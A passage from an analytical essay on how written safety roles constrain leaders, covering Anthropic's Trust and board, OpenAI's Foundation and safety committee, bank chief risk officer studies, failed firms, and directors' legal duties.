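|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, nobody switches | 4 | 3 | The Trust's side wins |
| One Trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| All seats filled, one Trust appointee switches | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |
| One Trust seat empty, one founder-backed director switches | 4 | 2 | The Trust's side wins |

Directors don't have to vote in blocs. Once elected, they owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement, even if the trustees disagree. Suppose the founders' three directors all oppose halting a release, and each of the Trust's four has an independent 85% chance of supporting a halt. All four would support it about 52% of the time. In practice, they would see the same evidence and talk to each other, so they would agree more often than this, but they might agree to let the release go ahead.

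Anthropic's board had the even split shown in the second row for at least five months. The Trust had not replaced Kreps by late October, when 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, still listed an empty seat on the board. According to loops, the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the Trust's three directors had wanted to stop something and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have decided. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a 3–3 vote to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

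It is unclear whether the tie-break and the board vacancy survived the listing, for which Anthropic adopted a new charter. Reports that the Trust "elects four of seven directors" describe its rights and don't show who holds the seats now. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) found a vacancy in the final prospectus, but it was among the five trustees, not on the board. If the board seat is still empty and the tie-break is gone, a tied motion would normally fail. This would favour management if it can release a model without asking the board, because directors who objected would need a majority to stop it.

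### The seat that employees can decide

The Trust has weaker control over one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one "designated" director, or a proposal by the Trust to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter. This appears to be one use of the employee share, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

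The Trust can therefore freely choose only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders. If the committee objected to its fourth choice, the staff would decide who had the majority.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects a company's nominating committee to be independent of management. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power has thus let a founder join the committee that can challenge one of the Trust's appointments. The trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. But Daniela Amodei is only one member, and she can't force a staff vote if the rest of the committee accepts the Trust's choice.

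Giving employees a formal vote might improve on November 2023, when OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could reject a director without threatening the company's survival. They would also have a specific person to judge and, presumably, time to hear both sides. But employees who own shares have the same financial reasons to favour speed as OpenAI's did, and staff would vote only after a board committee had opposed the Trust's candidate.

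### What the Trust may not decide

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, though they can give advice and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. It can do so only indirectly, if the directors it elects vote a decision down.

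The Trust's veto over risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals is a narrow exception. But the veto comes from a safety policy that the board can amend without the Trust's consent, so it is less secure than the right to elect directors.

Even the board may not get to decide on a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, says he doesn't think he has seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. A board can normally overrule its chief executive without such a mandate, but a mandate would put the release on the agenda automatically. Without one, somebody has to raise it. In the Monday case, that might be Narasimhan or Chris Liddell, a former White House official, who are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both apparently owe their seats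 to the Trust. They would have to know about the safety officer's objection, call a meeting and persuade two more directors before the launch.

The Trust's other option is to replace directors who won't act, but this is too slow for a launch that is days away. It is better suited to decisions that take months, such as whether to loosen the safety policy or keep the chief executive. The board must approve changes to the policy, so four determined directors could block a change. When Anthropic made its threshold for automated research harder to cross in July 2026, the Trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, but nobody has published how they voted.

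Directors who wanted to halt an important release would also have to consider Anthropic's bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Nearly all of this is for computing. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover that first year and leave some $46 billion. That is less than 6% of what it would still owe, so the later payments depend on revenue or new financing.

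Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no vote for directors. Their contracts give them influence in another way, by setting when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The Trust's directors are thus well protected from shareholders who want a faster launch, but less so from the superstakeholders described in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter.

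### Who can end the Trust?

The answer determines how safe the trustees are if they oppose the founders. In the 2023 design, Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making major changes to the Trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree. This route closed once the Trust could elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders decides without the trustees.

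The lawyers call the last route a "failsafe". It addresses the worry that overseers nobody can remove will do harm. Fried repeated this worry in an interview with Fortune (2026).

More recent accounts seem to disagree. Fried and Reiter (2026) still say that a large majority of investors can dismiss the guardians. But loops found nothing in the autumn 2026 charter that lets shareholders override the Trust. That charter required both the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes to convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

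All three may be right. According to loops, the failsafe must be in the trust agreement rather than the charter, and the agreement was not public in early October. Morley and his co-authors described one set of procedures covering both documents, so Anthropic may have moved the clause since 2023. Mowshowitz may mean the designated seat, where the committee and the staff can together defeat the Trust's choice. That wouldn't abolish the Trust, but it could prevent the Trust from having a majority of directors it had freely chosen.

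If the failsafe still exists, the founders' new share may have made it easier for them to use. Suppose the failsafe required two-thirds of the general vote, an invented threshold. The founders start with 50.1%, so they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or a third of the remaining votes. If it required 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. Their ordinary shares would already give them some of these. But the new share would give them no advantage if the failsafe counts only ordinary shares or requires each class to agree separately. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree, which suggests that the founders can't do it alone. Outsiders still don't know how many others the founders would need, and this is the most important unknown about the Trust.

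Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share to disappear one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing KSL quotes. Even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission ended up with the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but Anthropic considered that duty insufficient when it created the Trust.

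### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers than the Trust, but it is much less separate from the company it oversees. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, examined the plan because they supervise charities. Neither opposed it, and in return OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

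The agreement with California, as Stokel-Walker describes it, covers every director of the commercial company, whereas the Trust can appoint and remove only four of seven. It also lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general added that when the commercial company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

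In the Monday case, these powers would be much more useful than the right to choose directors. The committee could order OpenAI to wait for the remaining tests without dismissing anyone, showing that the company had broken its safety framework, or winning a majority of the commercial board. No published rule is known to give Anthropic's safety and risk committee the power to halt a release.

The weakness is that most of the people who were supposed to check the company were also responsible for running it well as a business. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the commercial company's board. If the Foundation had considered replacing the commercial directors for being too lenient with Altman, nearly everyone voting would have been deciding on their own seat.

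OpenAI has reduced this overlap somewhat. Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the Delaware conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors in that position. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Two independent directors can challenge decisions, and Kolter's committee can halt a release, but the two can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board on removing a director.

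Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's shares add to the problem, because at the 2025 valuation, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion that it could otherwise give away. Anthropic's trustees don't face this trade-off, because their share gives them no claim on profits.

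The two-thirds vote now needed to dismiss Altman is a further obstacle. Six non-employee directors served when the restructuring took effect, so any three could have kept him in office. The Foundation could replace directors who refused to dismiss him, but only if its own board, made up of the same people, voted to do so.

### Known uses of these powers

The two delays that Kolter described in court are the best-documented examples of either body restraining leadership. The committee got them by asking, backed by its power to halt a release, so they didn't depend on the Foundation's right to choose directors. There is no public case since the restructuring of the Foundation removing a commercial director for being too close to Altman.

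The Trust has appointed experienced executives to the board, including Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, but it is not known to have removed a director or to have chosen one over the founders' objection. The trustees and founders may agree, or they may settle their differences privately. The trustees may also be reluctant to oppose the people who created their role. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

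The long vacancy on the board is the clearest public evidence of how the trustees use their position, and it reflects poorly on them. The seat that gave the Trust its majority was empty from May until at least late October, while Anthropic loosened a safety threshold and prepared the founders' new share. During that time the trustees recruited two new trustees, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in June and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. A good director without conflicts of interest may have been hard to find, particularly while the company was preparing for a share sale. But trustees who expected a serious dispute with the founders would have had a strong reason to fill the board seat first.

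### Rivals without an outside body

At Meta, nobody outside the company has a comparable right to choose directors. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair, and his ten-vote shares give him roughly 60% of the votes. If Meta's directors sided with a safety officer against him, he could replace them at the next board election.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company, but together they control just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, so they could have the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dismissed. However, they have a large financial stake and no written duty to use their votes for safety.

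xAI has moved away from such arrangements. Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped this status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, another company that Musk controls. A director there who wanted to restrain him would depend on him for the seat.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, tried to get an outside check after it had sold itself. Google bought it in 2014 and agreed as part of the deal to create an ethics board, but the two companies never published a list of its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that senior managers had wanted a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful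 AI. Google had ended the talks that spring without agreeing. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to the rest of the company.

DeepMind's founders wanted the written constraint and Google refused it, so the case doesn't show whether an outside body could have restrained the founders. It does show that timing matters a great deal. DeepMind's leaders were asking Google to give up control of a business it had bought and was funding, and they could offer little in return except to stay. Anthropic's founders created the Trust while they still had the power to do so, and later investors had to accept it or invest elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit predated the commercial company and kept control in 2025 partly because two attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring in court. DeepMind had no such ally,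 and after 2014 any outside body with power over it would have needed Google's consent.

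## Did independent risk officers restrain chief executives in other industries?

Frontier AI companies are too few and too young for statistics on whether a safety officer restrains a chief executive, but banks have a longer record. A bank's closest equivalent to the safety officer in the Monday case is the chief risk officer. In one sample of large American banks, 40% had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, when the financial crisis nearly brought down several of the biggest. Having a risk officer wasn't enough, so researchers have asked whether banks with stronger ones did better.

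### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function every year with an index built from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
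- whether that person was among the bank's five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The ratio of the risk officer's pay to the chief executive's is a rough measure of the risk officer's standing, since a chief executive is more likely to listen to someone the bank pays almost as well. The ratio averaged 31%. But companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate most risk officers' pay.

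Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A typical bank lost 4.7% on such a day. Over 1995–2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on their index of risk management strength had tail risk about 5% lower than other banks. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was about 13%. A stronger risk function was therefore associated with a modestly smaller loss on a bad day, 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

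In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and much better profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these results, because the comparison doesn't adjust for hidden differences between banks.

The evidence was weaker for the outcome closest to an actual decision, which was how much a bank held of the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. Banks with strong risk functions seemed to hold fewer of these securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for larger banks holding disproportionately more of them.

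The study also tried to separate the risk officer's standing from the quality of the board committee. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer, while fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with an experienced, active committee. Neither factor explained the results as well as the full index. This fits the designers' view that a person who objects needs someone with authority who will listen.

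### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how American banks organised their risk management in 2006, including whom the risk officer answered to, with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The data on reporting lines covered 85 banks, most of them large, whose shares lost 26% on average. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse a bank did than otherwise similar banks.

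| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Share return | Return on equity, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24 | +10 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −28 | −17 |
| Risk officer sits on the executive board | −4 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) |
| Board has a separate risk committee | −31 | −24 |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +5 | +5 |

On these figures, the shares of banks with a risk committee did better than those of banks without one only if the committee met at least six or seven times a year. The average committee met about four times. Whether the risk officer sat on the executive board made no clear difference, but whom the officer reported to apparently made a very large difference.

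The gap of about 52 points between the two reporting lines is too large to take at face value. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. (Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had some interest in the standing of risk officers.)

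Aebi and his co-authors explain the result by saying that a chief executive wants growth, so a risk officer who reports to him may struggle to get a warning past him. They add that a powerful risk officer could cost shareholders money in good years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns in the crisis, but not in ordinary years. A chief executive who weakens the risk function may therefore hear no complaint from investors until a crisis has begun.

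### Did the risk officer cause the caution?

A cautious chief executive might hire a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer never changed a decision. The main weakness of both studies is that their results could reflect the chief executive's own restraint rather than constraint by the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that some banks had a lasting taste for risk that a bad experience didn't change. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. Banks with longer-serving chief executives also had weaker risk functions, as one would expect if established leaders prefer less supervision.

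They tried to deal with the problem in three ways:

1. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any part of its culture that stays the same.
2. They looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank may follow its peers, but what its peers did in 1999 shouldn't directly make its own loans safer in 2007. They used the peers' changes to predict each bank's score, and higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk.
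3. They took account of each bank's tail risk in the previous two years, in case past losses had led it both to strengthen the function and to cut back.

The second method is the most persuasive, but it isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face similar supervision, which could affect both their risk functions and their later losses. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result, and they consider it very difficult to separate the two explanations.

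Aebi and his co-authors had fewer ways to test for other explanations. They measured reporting lines before the crisis, so a bank's losses in 2008 can't have determined whom its risk officer reported to in 2006. Their result also held when they accounted for each bank's performance in 1998. But they say they had no valid statistical tool to rule out unmeasured differences between the banks.

### When the law required risk officers

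A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers partly avoids this problem, because the banks it affects hadn't chosen to have one. In the United States, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

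In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer with banks that already complied. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, so they tested whether it fell further at the banks that had to change. An equal or smaller fall at those banks would not be evidence that the new committees or officers had reduced risk.

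New committees made no measurable difference to banks' risk. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it and again found no effect from the committees. New risk officers seemed to make banks riskier, by 23% of the typical bank's risk. But only four banks had to appoint an officer, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

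A later version of the study used data up to 2018 and several measures of risk. Of its 120 tests, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise and 83% neither, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5% of tests.

Some sociologists think bank risk officers did harm. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined why banks bought more new and complex derivatives after appointing risk officers. Their sample was the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto. They suggest that many risk officers came to the job wanting to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, not to reduce risk. Newswise quotes Pernell as saying that when nobody was worried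 about banks failing, risk officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by trimming safety margins. Having a risk officer may also have made other managers feel free to take more risk.

It is again hard to tell cause from effect, because a bank planning to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations did have stronger risk functions. But Pernell and her co-authors' explanation, that people might neglect a risk because somebody clearly owns it, is plausible. It complicates the designers' argument, since Schuett worries that people neglect a risk when nobody clearly owns it.

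These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied whether a bank had a risk officer or committee, while Ellul and Yerramilli studied how much standing the officer had and how active the committee was. A bank can satisfy a legal requirement by giving someone a title and then ignoring them, much as companies adopted buyback plans they didn't carry out. Hines and Peters, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. *Risk governance*, a later study, found that whether a bank's board decided how much risk to take was strongly linked to the bank's performance and tail risk. This again suggests that what boards do matters, though the link could also arise because cautious banks choose good practices.

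### Four firms that failed

Official inquiries sometimes show what happened when a risk officer objected, which statistics can't. Because inquiries mostly investigate disasters, the following cases show how written roles fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, set a yearly limit on how much it was prepared to lose, and its risk staff measured its positions against that limit. From 2006 it expanded quickly in property and in loans for company takeovers. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, was among the executives who had reservations about this. Between December 2006 and December 2007, management raised the limit three times, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, according to Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. For several months in 2007, Lehman also left a large property investment out of the calculation, which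 hid that it was over the limit. It moved Antoncic to another job that year and replaced her with its former finance chief. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

Leadership got its way mainly by rewriting the rule. Omitting the investment came close to bypassing the rule, however, and Antoncic also lost her post. Valukas criticised some of these decisions but didn't think they gave creditors a good case against the executives for exceeding the limits. The limits were internal, and the law gave management wide discretion over them.

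**HBOS.** Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, and had to check that its controls met the regulator's requirements. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. Moore said his replacement came from sales and had never managed risk. HBOS and Crosby denied that he was dismissed for his warnings, and the accountancy firm KPMG, which HBOS hired to investigate, supported the bank. If Moore was right, Crosby removed the person overseeing the bank's controls because of his warnings.

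HBOS's need for a rescue in 2008 doesn't fully vindicate him, because his main concern was how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards provided stronger evidence in 2013, when it found that the bank's whole risk function had low status compared with the divisions that made the loans. The senior risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their next promotion would probably come from elsewhere in the bank. Someone in that position can have a clear written role and also have strong career reasons not to use it.

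The American broker MF Global created a strong risk role after a trader lost $141 million in 2008. Its chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, could take his concerns to the board. In 2010 a new chief executive, Jon Corzine, began buying large amounts of European government bonds with borrowed money. Roseman accepted the positions while they were smaller, but as they grew he told Corzine and the board that MF Global might not have enough cash if lenders demanded more security. He later testified to Congress that they had challenged his scenarios as implausible. The board raised the limit on the bond positions, and early in 2011 the company replaced Roseman with someone who reported to the chief operating officer.

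MF Global collapsed that October with about $6.3 billion of these bonds. The firm ran short of cash, as Roseman had feared, which could happen without any government defaulting. The firm's leaders had overridden his objection and got the board to rewrite the limit. He then lost his job, though it isn't certain that the bonds were the reason. Roseman had the direct access to directors that Aebi and his co-authors recommend, but the directors preferred Corzine's judgement.

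Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, although federal rules required a bank of its size to have one. During that time, interest rates rose and the bank's bonds lost value. The previous officer left the role in April, reportedly because the board thought she lacked the experience for a bank that had grown so quickly. Her successor took over around the end of the year, and the bank failed in March 2023.

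No objection from the risk officer is known to have led to the vacancy, so it isn't a clear case of leaders removing someone who opposed them. A change to the bank's model is more revealing. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the model showed too much exposure to interest rates, the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their money in place. This made the exposure look smaller, although the bank had sold nothing. The change resembles rewriting a rule, except that the bank kept the limit and changed the measurement. An AI company could similarly choose a less demanding test for a dangerous capability.

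### Auditors under pressure

Internal auditors are supposed to notice this kind of change and report it to the board. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the Wisconsin School of Business, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, asked North American heads of audit whether anyone had tried to interfere with their work. They received answers from 494 people, as the Journal of Accountancy reported in 2015. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the results:

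- 54.7% had received an instruction to leave out or change an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an instruction to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

Pressure on internal auditors ranged from threats of dismissal to cuts in their team's staff and budget. In Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, heads of audit who identified its source most often named the chief executive (38%), while more junior auditors most often named their own department.

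The first figure covers a whole career. If a typical respondent had spent ten years in such jobs, an annual chance of about 8% of being pressured would produce it. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more willing to answer. In a worldwide survey of more than 14,500 audit staff, a lower share, 23%, said that someone had told them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer.

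Neither survey shows how often auditors gave in. Executives who ask for a softer report may be trying to hide a problem or may think the auditor is wrong. But they would have little reason to interfere with a report that nobody would act on, so the pressure is also some evidence that audits matter.

### What carries over to AI companies

In several ways, a risk officer can succeed more easily at a bank than at an AI company. Banks have daily prices, records of past losses and decades of rules about how to measure risk. Supervisors can inspect their books, and some countries can hold managers personally liable. The risk staff at Lehman could compare a position with a limit in dollars. A safety officer at an AI company often has to warn about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened, using tests whose meaning is disputed. A chief executive who can dismiss a warning based on a dollar limit will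 probably find this kind easier to dismiss.

A bank also bears much of the loss when its loans go bad, so even a selfish chief executive has some reason to want a competent risk officer. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company. Its chief executive would therefore have less to gain from listening to a risk officer, and investors would have less reason to insist on it.

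Founder control probably makes it even harder for a risk officer to restrain a chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's finding about long-serving chief executives is only a correlation, but founders often serve for a long time and have unusual authority over their colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also a founder, though, and so has more standing than most bank risk officers had. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise, is closer to the arrangement that did badly in Aebi and his co-authors' small sample.

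AI companies have one advantage over banks, which is that the public release of a model is a single event they can plan for, so they can require a signature beforehand. Traders can change a bank's risks within hours, and a risk officer may find out only afterwards. The safety officer in the Monday case at least knows what she is objecting to and when it will happen. This advantage is smaller for models that staff already use inside the company, as OpenAI discovered in the summer of 2026.

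The EU Code could lead many AI companies to appoint their first chief risk officer. Judging by the results at American banks after Dodd-Frank, the title alone would probably change little. It would be more informative to know what the officer earns compared with the head of research, how often she meets directors without the chief executive, and who can move her to another job.

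## Do legal duties and regulators make written responsibilities bind?

The law can strengthen a written role by imposing penalties when a leader ignores it. A court can order directors to compensate the company, and a regulator can fine the company or, in some industries, bar the leader from working there again. Leaders of American AI companies have little reason to fear a ban, and the company would pay most of the fines.

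### The duty to oversee

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors and officers owe the companies. The relevant duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors to send it patients. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. The judge called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win a case on.

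The Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream made by Blue Bell had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the directors on operations. The court thought this wasn't enough, because directors must try to monitor whatever is "mission critical", which included food safety at a company that sold only ice cream. It let the lawsuit proceed.

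Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claims go ahead, partly because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and managers chose what safety information to pass on to the board. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

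Model safety would very probably count as mission critical for a frontier AI company, so these cases give its directors a good reason to get safety information through a channel the chief executive doesn't control. OpenAI's board lacked such a channel in 2023. The cases give directors much less reason to act on what they learn. Suppose the safety officer's objection in the Monday case reaches the board, and the directors discuss it for an hour and approve the release. If they honestly thought this was right, they face little legal risk. A safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes also protects directors from the claim that they had no system for monitoring safety, even if it never delays a model.

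In January 2023, a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The judge held that the company's head of human resources had to watch for serious problems in his own area and report them upwards. For a chief executive, that area is the whole company. The ruling gives a safety officer a legal reason to take her worry to the board, but it could make her liable if she knowingly keeps quiet. The lawsuit failed that March, when the judge dismissed the claims against the directors. The board could then decide whether McDonald's should sue its former officer, and the shareholders could not continue the case without the board.

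### Why leaders rarely pay

As the McDonald's case shows, the claim belongs to the company, and shareholders can normally take it over only by showing that the board can't judge the matter fairly. They must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for it. If a court lets a claim proceed, the parties usually settle, and insurers often pay.

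A further limit, which matters more for AI, is that Delaware's judges are much more willing to punish directors for letting a company break the law than for letting it take a foolish risk. In 2009, a court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market, because judging such risks is part of running a bank. Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds lost a similar case in 2022, after Russian hackers used its product to break into its customers' systems. The court accepted that the directors had overseen cybersecurity poorly, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

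Releasing a dangerous model may be legal. If it is, a chief executive who overrules the safety officer is taking a business risk, and a court would probably not intervene. But if the law requires the company to follow its own safety framework, as California's now does, skipping a promised test would break the law, and directors who knowingly allowed it would be in a much weaker legal position.

A shareholder lawsuit against Meta's leaders gives some idea of how this might work. The shareholders sought $8 billion, claiming that Zuckerberg and other leaders had knowingly let the company break a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. The trial began in Delaware in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day for a sum later reported as $190 million. No court decided whether the claims were true, but Zuckerberg, a founder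 who controlled the shareholders' vote, still had to face a trial.

The public benefit purpose adds little that outsiders could use. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors balance profit against the public benefit, and they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a suit far easier to bring, since 2% of a company worth $500 billion would be $10 billion. But the directors need only show that they had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and reached a decision that some sensible person could approve. Shareholders also have little financial reason to sue over a reckless release that makes a profit and harms only strangers, because the company loses no money until the strangers or a regulator sue.

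A company can also leave Delaware. Musk reincorporated SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in Texas in 2024. The following year Texas passed a law letting listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf.

### Britain's signed statements of responsibility

British banks are the closest test of whether writing down each leader's responsibilities changes anything. After HBOS and other banks failed in 2008, a parliamentary commission complained that regulators could hardly ever prove that a particular executive was to blame. The UK responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016.

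1. A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a top job, such as chief executive or chief risk officer.
2. Each senior manager signs a statement listing what he or she is responsible for, and the bank keeps a map that shows how the statements fit together.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up whose area it was. They can fine that person, or bar them from the industry, for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

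In the first version of the law, managers would have had to prove that they took reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulators must prove that a manager didn't take reasonable steps.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published an evaluation in December 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because firms were answering their own supervisor about their own staff. Still, it suggests that people took the statements seriously before the regulators had punished more than one or two people.

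Punishments have remained few. Three cases show what the regime can do to people near the top:

| Person | What the regulators found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower in 2016 | £642,430 in 2018 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Didn't check properly that a supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems in 2018 | £81,620 in 2023 |
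| Crispin Odey, founder of a hedge fund | Removed the committee that was due to hear a disciplinary case against him in 2021 | £1.8 million and a ban in 2025, which he challenged |

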